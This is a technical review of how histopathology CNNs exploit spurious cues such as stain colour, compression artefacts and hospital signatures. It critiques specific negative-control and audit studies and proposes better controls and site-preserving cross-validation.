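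*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of nearly this situation. Shape predicted the label about 85% of the time. Colour agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p increased from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary model's training accuracy rose towards 99% while its test accuracy fell to 14%. A model that could use only shape stayed near 85% on both. At p = 0.98, a model that used only colour would have scored 2% on the test, so the ordinary model presumably still used shape to some extent.

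Researchers often use a similar test called Colored MNIST, made from handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets and 10% of the time in the test set. Researchers designed these experiments so that colour is the better predictor in training and then reverses, so the results show that a model can rely on a misleading cue but not how often this happens.

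A drop in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that a network used a shortcut. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a model trained to tell men from women only on pictures of people with black hair. Hair colour could not have helped it in training, yet it was less confident on people with grey hair. An unfamiliar stain could likewise lower a network's accuracy even if stain never predicted the diagnosis in training.

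### Underspecification: networks that tie on validation

If colour gave the right answer 90% of the time at the training hospitals instead of 95%, the two networks would score equally well. Something arbitrary, such as the random starting weights, could then determine which one the developer got. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

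They looked for such ties by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

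The same researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the difference was still significant in a test that allowed for the small sample (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A new slide scanner poses much the same problem. A parallel experiment on skin photographs gave weaker evidence, since only one of four skin types showed more variation than chance would easily explain.

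Models that rely on different cues are likely to get similar validation scores when those cues occur together in the training data. Genetic variants often occur together, so D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure, each using different representatives from groups of nearly interchangeable variants. The models performed similarly on British participants but much less similarly on other participants. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on British participants would have been close to choosing one at random for everyone else.

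Training may also favour the shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied simple linear classifiers on tasks that were easy to solve without any spurious feature. Gradient descent still produced classifiers that used the spurious feature. The researchers traced this to a geometric and a statistical effect of the spurious correlation on the training data.

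### Misspecification: the best score goes to a worse network

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) calls it "misspecification" when the model with the best validation score is not the best one on new data. The 95% colour network is an example. A developer who learns which model is better has to accept a lower validation score to use it, whereas switching between tied networks leaves the score unchanged.

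They show how this can happen in a linear model. It predicts a number y, which here could be the share of a patch that is tumour. The original allows any number of features, but one of each kind is enough to see the trade-off:

```
y     = γ · x_inv + ε_inv
x_spu = y + α · ε_spu
```

- x_inv is the invariant feature, such as a measurement of nuclear shape.
- γ is the strength of its relation to y, which is the same at every hospital.
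- ε_inv is random noise, the part of y that x_inv does not predict.
- x_spu is the spurious feature, such as the shade of the stain, which follows y imperfectly.
- ε_spu is the random noise in that shade.
- α is the size of the shade noise, and it differs between hospitals.

Suppose γ is 1, both noise terms have a variance of 1, and α is 0.5 at the training hospitals. A model that uses only x_inv predicts y = x_inv. Its error is ε_inv, so its mean squared error is 1 at every hospital.

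Now add the shade. The weights that minimise the error at the training hospitals are:

weight on x_spu = 1 / (1 + α²) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

weight on x_inv = α² / (1 + α²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

With these weights, the prediction misses y by 0.2 ε_inv − 0.8 α ε_spu. The mean squared error is therefore 0.04 + 0.64 α², where α now takes its value at whichever hospital uses the model:

| Shade noise α | Error using tissue only | Error using tissue and shade |
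|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training hospitals) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

The shade reduces the error until α reaches about 1.22 and increases it beyond that. The association never reverses in this model. Even at α = 2 the shade carries some information, and the ideal weights would be 0.2 on shade and 0.8 on tissue. The error increases because the model keeps weights that were fitted where the shade was more reliable. To correct them, the developer needs slides from the new hospital. In this simple model these slides don't have to be labelled, because only α differs between hospitals and the developer can measure the variance of x_spu − x_inv, which is 1 + α², without knowing y.

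Teney and colleagues prove a general version. Adding a spurious feature always lowers the error on data like the training data, and it raises the error on new data if the noise in that feature changes enough. (Their printed theorem has the terms of the subtraction in the wrong order, but the proof gives these signs.)

A linear formula cannot show how often CNNs behave this way, but the same researchers found the inverse pattern on tissue from a hospital left out of training and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. One of the four consists of bird photographs in which the link between species and background reverses between training and test. On these photographs, the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy generally did not have the best test accuracy.

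### Why the two accuracies often rise together

Large comparisons have mostly found that models with better scores on familiar data also do better on new data, which suggests that misspecification is not the rule. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on data like the training data, against out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on data from a different source. On a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a rising straight line. R² (1 is a perfect line) was at least 0.995 for two remakes of a standard photo collection and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The models were usually less accurate on the new data but kept their ranking, so choosing a model by validation score would have worked.

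Mild shifts can explain this. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes hypothetical test sets that mix easy and hard images in different proportions. Suppose every network gets all the easy images right, and the share of hard images rises from 20% to 40%. The accuracy of a network that gets half the hard images right falls from 90% to 80%, while that of a network that gets three-quarters of them right falls from 95% to 90%, so the better network stays ahead.

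Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive the trend from two conditions. A stronger model must be right on nearly every image that a weaker one gets right, and the shift must not greatly change how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs. Among 66 models that classify everyday photographs, the weaker model of a pair was right where the stronger was wrong on less than 9% of images. Similar models can still depart from the trend if the shift is large. Mania and Sra construct three such models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% that score 50%, 90% and 90% after a large shift.

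Likewise, in the two-cue example, the tissue network is right and the colour network wrong on only 4.5% of images from the training hospitals, which is well within the range for ordinary photographs. This share rises to 45% at the new hospital, but nothing in the validation images indicates that it will.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a linear trend appears in a simple mathematical model if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. With many dimensions, a random shift barely affects the features a given classifier uses, but a change of stain directly affects a network that uses stain. Miller and colleagues list tissue slides from different hospitals among the exceptions to the trend.

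Critics also question how researchers have measured the trend. According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies often discarded models with lower validation scores or trained every model for the same number of passes, so they could not have seen a trade-off. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most datasets that show the trend don't contain the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful.

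Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a source absent from training. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The researchers had searched for a subset with a negative correlation, which makes the result less surprising. But they confirmed it on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets still showed a positive correlation.

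The rising trend is good evidence that validation scores are useful when the new images differ only mildly from the old ones, but a validation score can't show whether a new hospital's images meet that condition.

### What information would separate the networks

Validation images can sometimes show which cue a network relies on, if someone records the suspected cue for each image. In the two-cue example, colour gives the wrong diagnosis in 50 of the 1,000 validation images. The tissue network gets 45 of those right and the colour network gets none. To score these images separately, the developer must already suspect colour. If colour and diagnosis match perfectly in the training hospitals, there are no such images to score.

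Slides from other hospitals help show what a model relies on if the association is different there. A second cancer centre with the same staining habits would give 95% against 90% again. Using slides from several hospitals can also improve training. In the linear example, the best weight on shade is 0.8 where α is 0.5 and 0.5 where α is 1, whereas a model that uses tissue alone gives tissue a weight of 1 in both cases. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, penalises a model when the best weights for its features differ between sources.

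This method has had mixed results. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which the method selects a model that does worse on new data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, was as good as the best of them. They also argue that any such method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. If developers choose it using validation images from the training hospitals, they can reintroduce the shortcut that the method was meant to remove.

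Developers can also change the image directly. If they alter only the stain colour and the prediction changes, the network depends on colour. Some of that dependence may be legitimate, since malignant nuclei tend to take up more haematoxylin.

A developer who knows before training that colour comes mainly from the laboratory can remove it, at the risk of losing real evidence. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes a test of this on coloured digits. With 500 training images, a model given grey digits was 82.0% accurate on the shifted test, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training on the coloured ones. With 2,000 images the gap was smaller, at 93.0% against 90.0%, probably because the digits' shapes are so informative once a model has enough examples to learn them. More images would not close the gap in the two-cue example, where the tissue cue is right at most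 90% of the time and colour is still the more accurate cue at the training hospitals.

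## Controlled experiments that hide the tissue structure

Researchers can test a benchmark for shortcuts by removing the part of each image that a pathologist would use and training a network on what is left. If nothing related to the disease remains, the network should do no better than guessing. This is a negative control, a test in which a sound method should find nothing.

In March 2026, Okonoda and colleagues published a test of this kind on thirteen public collections of cancer images. Their networks classified tiny crops with accuracies as high as 93%, which the team took as a sign of bias in the benchmarks. Several of these scores are no better than a program would get by giving every image the same label. Others are well above this, but a small crop of stained tissue still shows the tissue's colour, so these higher scores may partly reflect the disease.

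### Networks trained on 20-pixel crops

Six of the thirteen collections contain tissue slides: PathMNIST, the IDC patches, and BreakHis at each of its four magnifications. A program cut five 20 × 20 pixel squares from every image, one from each corner and one from the centre. This produced five new datasets per collection, with the original labels. The researchers trained VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and Inception V3 on each dataset. They used the same settings as for the full images and enlarged the crops to each network's input size.

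PathMNIST patches are 224 pixels wide at full size, and each pixel is 0.5 µm wide. A crop from one patch shows tissue 10 µm across, about the width of a large nucleus. It covers less than 1% of the patch's area, too little for any pathologist to judge the shape of a gland.

| Collection | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on crops |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Up to 98.7% | 82.0% to 90.1% |
| BreakHis, four magnifications | Up to 95% | Up to 88% |
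| IDC patches | Above 89% | About 85% or higher |

Okonoda and colleagues compared the crop scores with 50% and concluded that the networks "did not solely learn from cancer-specific visual features". They warn that benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well CNNs detect cancer. They didn't investigate what the networks used instead, though they suggest PathMNIST crops keep colours and textures that correlate with the labels.

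The skin, ultrasound and CT collections gave similar results, with the networks usually scoring above 50% on the crops. On one skin collection, however, all four networks scored exactly 93.42% on all four corners, as would happen if every network gave every crop the same label.

### Scores that match a single repeated answer

Guessing gives 50% only if the test set has equal numbers of cancer and benign images. Okonoda and colleagues therefore repeated some experiments with classes of equal size. For PathMNIST they used 9,366 images per class, and every network still scored above 80% on the crops. However, the detailed results show the test set was not balanced.

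Three column headings in that table seem to be in the wrong order. For Inception V3 on bottom-left crops, it lists an accuracy of 81.36%, a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 81.36%, an F1 of 100% and a precision of 89.73%. These can't all be right, because F1 reaches 100% only when precision and recall both do. The numbers fit if precision is 81.36%, recall is 100% and F1 is 89.73%:

F1 = 2 × 0.8136 × 1 / (0.8136 + 1) = 0.8973

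A recall of 100% means the network labelled every positive image as positive. Since its accuracy equals its precision and is below 100%, it must have labelled every negative image as positive too. Its accuracy is therefore the share of positive images in the test set, which would be 50% if the two classes were the same size.

The exact figure, 81.3649%, equals 5,842 out of 7,180, and 7,180 is the number of images in the standard PathMNIST test set. The researchers probably balanced the training images and left the test images alone. With these totals, it is possible to work out how many images of each class the networks got right. For the centre crops:

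| Network | Accuracy | Larger class correct (of 5,842) | Smaller class correct (of 1,338) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82.7% | 5,651 | 284 | 59.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.9% | 5,838 | 115 | 54.3% |
| ResNet50 | 82.0% | 5,805 | 82 | 52.7% |
| Inception V3 | 81.4% | 5,842 | 2 | 50.1% |

Inception V3's balanced accuracy is almost exactly 50%, the score of a program that always gives the same answer. Training on the crops taught it essentially nothing it could use on the test images, and taught the other three networks little. DenseNet121's balanced accuracy on full images, calculated the same way, is 97.2%.

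The researchers intended the smaller class to be tumour and its supporting tissue, but it may not be. *Unifying Multiple Foundation Models for Advanced Computational Pathology* (2025) lists the number of patches of each type in the underlying NCT-CRC-HE images. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) list the numbers for the training part alone in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*. Subtracting the training numbers from the totals leaves 1,654 cancer patches and 5,526 cancer-free ones in the test set, which doesn't match the 5,842 and 1,338 in the results.

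The number of fat patches does match, because subtracting the 10,407 in the training part from the total of 11,745 leaves 1,338. The balanced class size of 9,366 is also nine-tenths of 10,407, rounded down. The experiment therefore seems to have compared fat with everything else. A simple programming error could explain this. The dataset's files number the tissue types from 0 to 8, with fat as 0, so a program that read 0 as "no cancer" and any other number as "cancer" would divide the images this way.

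This makes the result stranger, because fat is pale and should be easy to recognise from colour. A network trained on equal numbers of fat and non-fat crops should have found many more than 2 of the 1,338 fat crops. The training or testing may have had another fault, so the balanced PathMNIST results are poor evidence for or against a shortcut.

The earlier PathMNIST experiment, without balancing, is harder to check because the paper reports only accuracy. On the standard test set, always predicting the majority class would give 77.0% accuracy with the intended labels and 81.4% if the task was again fat against everything else. The lowest crop score, 82.0%, barely exceeds 81.4%. The highest, 90.1% for Inception V3 on centre crops, is well above both baselines.

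### BreakHis crops and a duplicated table

At 40× magnification, BreakHis has 1,995 images, of which 1,370 are malignant. (Okonoda and colleagues print 652 benign images, but the total requires 625.) Always answering "malignant" would be right 68.7% of the time. The crop scores at this magnification were:

| Network | Accuracy across the five crop positions |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.7% to 72.7% |
| Inception V3 | 68.0% to 69.1% |
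| ResNet50 | 55.2% to 58.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 54.7% to 56.4% |

VGG16 labelled almost all the bottom-left crops malignant, although its results look best. Its recall was 99.79% and its accuracy was 72.18%. Out of 1,000 crops with the same mix of classes, 687 malignant and 313 benign, it would classify about 722 correctly, including about 686 malignant ones. The other 36 would be benign, or about 12% of all the benign crops.

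DenseNet121 and ResNet50 scored below the majority-class rate but had slightly higher balanced accuracy than VGG16. If the test images had the usual mix of classes, all four networks had a balanced accuracy between 55% and 58% on the bottom-left crops. The crops therefore contained at most a weak signal.

Okonoda and colleagues also repeated the 40× experiment with 405 images per class. Most of the networks scored 70–80% on the crops. The paper does not give the class counts of the test set. If the test set was balanced, these scores show a much stronger signal than the main 40× results did. If it kept the original mix, as in PathMNIST, 70% is close to what a network would score by giving the same answer for every image.

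Two of the other balanced experiments have a different error. The tables for a breast ultrasound collection and for ISIC-2018, a skin collection, contain the same 24 rows of numbers to four decimal places, but the labels "original images", "bottom left" and "centre" are attached to different rows. In the ultrasound table, DenseNet121 classifies 85.8% of bottom-left corners correctly but only 61.2% of full images. The skin table gives the 85.8% for full images, which is far more plausible. The numbers probably come from the skin experiment, in which case the paper contains no detailed balanced results for ultrasound.

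The skin results have the same problem as PathMNIST. On crops, the networks were right about 63% of the time but found fewer than 9% of the cancers, because they labelled nearly everything benign. The other figures in the table imply that about 62% of the test images were benign, so labelling every image benign would have been about as accurate.

### Crop results that hold up

The IDC result is much stronger. The collection has 198,738 patches without invasive ductal carcinoma and 78,786 with it. The majority-class rate is therefore:

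198,738 / 277,524 = 71.6%

A program that labels every patch "no cancer" would be right on 72% of them. Even the weakest network, ResNet50, scored about 85% on the crops, so class imbalance cannot explain the results. The best BreakHis crop score, 88%, is also far above the majority-class rate, which is between 67% and 70% at all four magnifications.

Patient overlap between the training and test sets could account for some of the BreakHis score. Okonoda and colleagues do not mention keeping each patient's images in the same set. Every BreakHis patient has either only benign or only malignant images, so a network that learns to recognise a patient's stain can classify that patient's other images correctly. Overlap matters less for the IDC patches, because a typical slide supplies patches of both classes.

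The more serious problem is that the IDC crops still contain medical information. The original patches are only 50 × 50 pixels, so each crop contains 16% of the patch. Pathologists outlined the tumour on each slide, and a patch counts as positive if it lies within the outline, so a corner of a positive patch is usually tumour too. Cancer can make tissue more purple, so the colour of a crop may indicate disease.

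Cropping works better as a negative control for other kinds of image. The corner of a skin photograph may show only healthy skin, and the corner of an ultrasound image may be black. A tissue patch usually has no such border. Okonoda and colleagues acknowledge that the IDC crops contain small fractions of breast tissue, but still treat any score above chance as a sign of bias.

Their experiment doesn't show what information a network trained on full images uses. They trained new networks on the crops, so the scores measure how much information the crops contain. A network given the whole patch might use the same information, or it might rely mainly on the shapes of cells and glands. The IDC patches contain a strong local signal that correlates with cancer, but the crop scores don't show whether it comes from disease or the laboratory.

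### Classifiers that receive only colour

One way to identify the signal is to discard shape and keep only colour. Kheiri and colleagues did this in May 2026 with four collections: PathMNIST, BreakHis, the IDC patches and LungHist700, a set of 700 lung images. They reduced each image to a short list of numbers that shuffling its pixels would not change. The simplest version has nine numbers: the mean, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of the red, green and blue values.

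Another version uses histograms, dividing the 256 brightness levels of each colour channel into 16 ranges and recording the share of pixels in each. Adding each channel's mean and standard deviation gives 54 numbers per image. A third version uses hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The researchers ran four standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, on each version and measured balanced accuracy.

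| Task | Chance | Best colour-only result |
|---|---|---|
| BreakHis 100×, benign or malignant | 50% | 89% |
| PathMNIST, normal or abnormal | 50% | 87% |
| IDC patches, cancer or none | 50% | 85% |
| LungHist700, benign or one of two cancers | 33% | 79% |
| BreakHis 40×, benign or malignant | 50% | 77% |
| PathMNIST, nine tissue types | 11% | 74% |
| BreakHis 40×, four cancer subtypes | 25% | 38% |

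The IDC score is close to what the CNNs achieved on crops, although the two studies used different measures. Colour alone may therefore explain most of the crop result. Colour was much less useful for distinguishing breast cancer subtypes, which is consistent with how pathologists rely on the arrangement of cells for that task.

These scores are the best of twelve combinations of features and classifiers, so luck inflates them somewhat. On BreakHis at 100×, the twelve scores ranged from 67% to 89%, and the second-best was 82%. The paper doesn't explain how it divided the images into training and test sets. If images from the same patient appeared in both, the classifier could have used colour to identify the patient. In PathMNIST, the "abnormal" group includes debris and lymphocytes (immune cells) as well as tumour, so that score doesn't measure cancer detection.

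The results at 200× appear to contain an error. All twelve scores for separating benign from malignant images fall between 30% and 39%, well below the 50% balanced accuracy expected from random guessing. They look more like the scores for the four-subtype task. On that task, eleven of the twelve scores at 200× are identical to those at 100×, which suggests a copying mistake. Kheiri and colleagues call the benign-versus-malignant scores close to random and argue that colour becomes less informative at high magnification, but a new experiment is needed to test this.

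Kheiri and colleagues propose using colour to screen slides before a larger network examines them, because it takes little computation. This screening would need testing in each laboratory, because staining differs between laboratories.

### Colour and compression faults in NCT-CRC-HE

In the NCT-CRC-HE dataset, disease, tissue type and image processing can all contribute to the same score. The dataset has 100,000 training patches and a test set of 7,180 patches from 50 other patients. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024, *NCT-CRC-HE*) examined it after noticing inconsistent published results and odd learning curves.

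They first reduced each patch to its average red, green and blue values and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Using only these three numbers, it identified the correct tissue type, out of nine, for 53.8% of the test patches. Always guessing fat, the most common type in the test set, would be correct for 18.6%. A histogram of 48 numbers increased the accuracy to 82.2%. No test patients appear in the training set, so patient overlap cannot explain these results.

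The score varied greatly between tissue types:

| Tissue type | Three average colours | Colour histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Blank background | 99.5% | 100% |
| Fat | 75.2% | 94.2% |
| Tumour | 48.6% | 89.5% |
| Normal lining of the colon | 30.5% | 60.5% |
| Supporting tissue around the tumour | 20.7% | 46.1% |

Some of this has a biological explanation. Fat looks pale because processing dissolves it and leaves mostly empty space, and blank background has no tissue to stain. The histogram did much worse on the normal lining of the colon, the tissue that a cancer detector most needs to distinguish from tumour.

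Other differences come from file preparation. The patches are in TIFF format, which can store an image without loss, but they had already gone through JPEG compression. JPEG discards detail within each block of 8 × 8 pixels, and strong compression leaves a visible checkerboard. Ignatov and Malivenko estimated a JPEG quality of 30–60% for many fat and background patches and above 70% for debris and the normal lining. A network could use the checkerboard to tell these types apart.

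Cropping does not remove this trace, because any 20 × 20 square contains at least one complete 8 × 8 block. Image processing affected the classes unequally in NCT-CRC-HE, the source of the PathMNIST images that Okonoda and colleagues used. They had assumed that it affects all classes equally and so cannot create differences between them. The unequal processing makes a non-biological cue more likely in their crops, but it doesn't show how much the networks used that cue.

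The colours also have faults. The dataset's creators applied stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each image to resemble a reference. Almost half of the debris patches in the test set came out with an intense blue tint. Ignatov and Malivenko think that the adjustment produced blue values above 255, the maximum the files can store, and that the software cut them to 255. Most background patches are so corrupted that they no longer show anything biological.

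Rodrigues and colleagues also found strongly blue patches in the published training set. When they applied the same normalisation method to the unadjusted originals, no debris patch passed their threshold for excessive blue. The excess blue therefore came from the settings or reference image that the dataset's creators used, not from the method.

To find out whether trained networks depend on these features, Ignatov and Malivenko altered the test images without retraining. They compared DeepCMorph, a large network designed to recognise cell shapes, with their own smaller EfficientNet-B0:

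| Change to the test images | DeepCMorph | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| JPEG quality of 40% | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| JPEG quality of 20% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| Largest hue shift, worse direction | 91.3% | 95.7% |

They conclude that large networks rely more on superficial image properties, but the comparison can't establish that because the networks differ in more than size. Ignatov and Malivenko had trained EfficientNet-B0 on images with random blur, noise and colour changes, which would make it more tolerant of them. Heavy compression also destroys fine detail in nuclei, so a network that correctly relies on nuclei could lose accuracy too. Still, both networks remained far above the colour histogram's 82.2%, even after the largest hue shift.

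### What networks can do without colour

Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether colour is sufficient for a high score, and whether it is necessary, on 13,500 patches from the version of NCT-CRC-HE without stain normalisation. A simple classifier given 40 colour measurements identified 82.3% of tissue types correctly. It still scored between 77.3% and 81.3% after normalisation, depending on which of six methods was used.

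They then trained EfficientNet-B0 on the images themselves. It scored 91.0% in colour and 89.5% in greyscale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the information that colour provides is therefore also available from brightness, texture and shape. The colour network may still have relied on colour, because the researchers trained a new network on the greyscale images, and that network could have learned to use cues that the colour network didn't need.

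Converting images to greyscale does not isolate tissue structure either. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave the simple classifier measurements from greyscale images, it still scored 60.4% without any information about where pixels were. Fat and background are brighter than most tissue, and they remain brighter in greyscale. A greyscale test can rule out dependence on hue but not on overall brightness, which also varies between laboratories.

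The same study tried to measure the effect of compression separately. The researchers filtered the images to keep only fine detail, where most compression traces occur, or only broader patterns, then trained a classifier on measures of image distortion. On the published, colour-normalised images, accuracy was 55.4% without filtering, 40.0% with only fine detail and 56.7% with only broader patterns. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that compression is not the main reason the tissue types are easy to separate.

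That conclusion is reasonable for their classifier, but an accuracy of 40.0% is still far above the 14% expected from always choosing the most common type. Fine detail also includes the real texture of nuclei, which the filter can't separate from the effects of compression. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of only 240 images, which would give each a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A classifier that receives only distortion measures may also use different information from a CNN trained on the whole image.

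### Designing a better negative control

A better control would use images with no evidence of disease. Blank glass from the edge of a slide is a good choice because it shows the scanner's colour and the compression but no tissue. If a network can predict from blank glass whether the rest of the slide contains cancer, it must be using a non-biological cue. The test requires whole slides, some with cancer and some without. Patch datasets such as the IDC set are unsuitable because cancer and benign patches from one slide share the same glass.

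Blank glass can't reveal every shortcut, because it takes up little or no stain. A series of tests that each leave a little more of the image would help locate the signal:

| What the network receives | What it can use | What a score above chance would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Blank glass | Scanner colour, compression | A non-biological shortcut is available |
| Benign tissue from slides with and without cancer | The above, plus stain and benign tissue | Probably a shortcut, unless the tumour has altered nearby tissue |
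| Whole patch with its pixels shuffled | Colour and brightness | Colour predicts the label, because of disease, preparation or both |
| Small crop of tissue | Colour, fine texture, parts of cells | The label is predictable without tissue architecture |
| Whole patch in greyscale | Brightness, texture, shape | The label is predictable without hue |

For the tests with benign tissue and small crops, pathologists should also try to classify the images without knowing the diagnosis. If they do better than chance, the images still contain medical information and the test isn't a true negative control. Even if they don't, some biological signal may remain, because a network can measure slight differences in colour that people don't notice.

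The researchers should keep each patient's images together when they split the data, and report sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy on the test set. The PathMNIST results show that balancing only the training images is not enough. They should also publish the number of test images in each class so readers can calculate the majority-class rate.

The best way to measure how well a network would score by chance is to shuffle the diagnoses among patients, giving all of a patient's images the same new label, then retrain the network and record its score. If the images had no connection to the diagnoses, the score with the real diagnoses would have only a 1 in 200 chance of being higher than the scores from 199 such shuffles. The diagnoses are shuffled by patient because shuffling image by image would ignore the resemblance between images from the same patient.

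Chance-level accuracy on a control is informative only if the experiment could have detected a shortcut. With 100 independent test patients, half of them with cancer, and one crop from each, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 55% would be hard to distinguish from guessing. Researchers can check the method by adding a shortcut on purpose, for example by compressing the cancer images more heavily than the benign ones. If the network still scores 50% on the crops, the control is too weak to detect that cue.

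Finally, the researchers need to change one property of the full-size test images at a time and test the network they intend to use on the changed images. If blank glass predicts the diagnosis but these changes hardly affect the network's outputs, the benchmark contains a shortcut that the network mostly doesn't use.

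## Audits of training data: hospital, patient and disease entangled

In an audit, researchers examine a collection of images without changing them, whereas in a controlled experiment they change the images and measure the effect on a network's score. Auditors check whether a variable such as the hospital, the patient's age or the tumour's grade is associated with the label, and whether a network can predict that variable from the slides. If both are true, any network trained on the collection could use the variable as a shortcut. An audit gives much weaker evidence about whether a particular network does so.

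Audits need data that record far more about each patient than a diagnosis. The largest audits so far have therefore used data gathered for cancer genetics or routine care, and most of the networks they examined predict something other than whether a slide contains cancer.

### Recognising the hospital

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 slides from 24 tumour types, with clinical and genetic data. Hundreds of hospitals and other institutions supplied the tissue. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) audited slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients, covering six cancers: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, and two types of lung cancer.

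Patient records showed that age, ancestry, hormone-receptor status, tumour subtype and three-year outcome among breast cancer patients all differed between hospitals by more than chance would explain. The University of Chicago was the only site where most patients had African ancestry. For all six cancers, some hospitals contributed more advanced tumours than others. A network that identified the hospital could therefore predict any of these characteristics better than chance.

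Howard and colleagues then trained a CNN to identify the hospital from patches of tumour. Its average AUC for distinguishing one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A network given only clinical details, such as stage and ancestry, had an average AUC of 0.623. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the CNN's ability to recognise hospitals.

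Stain normalisation did not solve the problem. Greyscale conversion lowered the AUC most, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer with every method. The hospitals also differed in texture, measured by how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together. After colour adjustment, every texture measure still differed more between hospitals than any simple colour measure did. Removing these texture differences too would be risky, because texture also carries information about the tumour.

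To compare the effects of staining and biology, the researchers ran a simulation with breast slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. The network's task was to identify 23 target slides from a set of 69. The researchers varied how many of the target tumours lacked oestrogen receptors, a biological difference that affects how tissue looks, and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of some target slides by up to 5%. When all 23 had altered colours, the AUC was 1.00, and the most effective greyscale method lowered it only to 0.934.

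These values are similar to those for recognising real hospitals, so Howard and colleagues conclude that preparation and scanning matter more than differences between patients. In the simulation, a slight colour change was enough to produce such scores. The simulation can't establish that real hospitals differ mainly in colour, and the researchers did not test the effects of scanners or file compression separately.

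### Keeping each hospital in one fold

In ordinary cross-validation, patients from every hospital are in both the training and test folds, so a network can score better by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues propose preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. This is the same precaution as splitting BreakHis by patient, but applied to hospitals.

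Hospitals differ in their patients, so grouping them at random could put most of the positive cases in one fold. Suppose six hospitals supply 240 tumours, half of which have a certain mutation:

| Hospital | Mutation | No mutation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 |
| C | 25 | 15 |
| D | 15 | 25 |
| E | 20 | 20 |
| F | 20 | 20 |

To make three folds:

1. Divide the totals by three. Each fold should have 40 tumours with the mutation and 40 without.
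2. Try a grouping of whole hospitals and measure how far it is from that target. Pairing A with C, B with D, and E with F gives folds of 55 and 25, 25 and 55, and 40 and 40. Four of these six counts are off by 15. Squaring the errors and adding them gives 4 × 15² = 900.
3. Try the other groupings and keep the one with the smallest total. Pairing A with B, C with D, and E with F gives 40 and 40 in every fold, for a total of 0.
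4. Train on hospitals C to F and test on A and B. Then repeat the process with each of the other two folds as the test set.

In general, the quantity to minimise is:

error = sum over all folds and classes of (number of that class in the fold − total of that class / number of folds)²

Dozens of hospitals can be grouped in too many ways to try each one, so Howard and colleagues used optimisation software to find the best grouping.

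The choice of split changes the score of a network that recognises only the hospital. With an ordinary split, such a network can give each hospital's most common answer. It will be right for 30 tumours each from A and B, 25 each from C and D, and 20 each from E and F, which is 150 out of 240, or 62.5%. When each hospital stays in one fold, the network is trained on no examples from the test hospitals and should be right about half the time.

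Howard and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. Their software balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of them. Seven others had substantial imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

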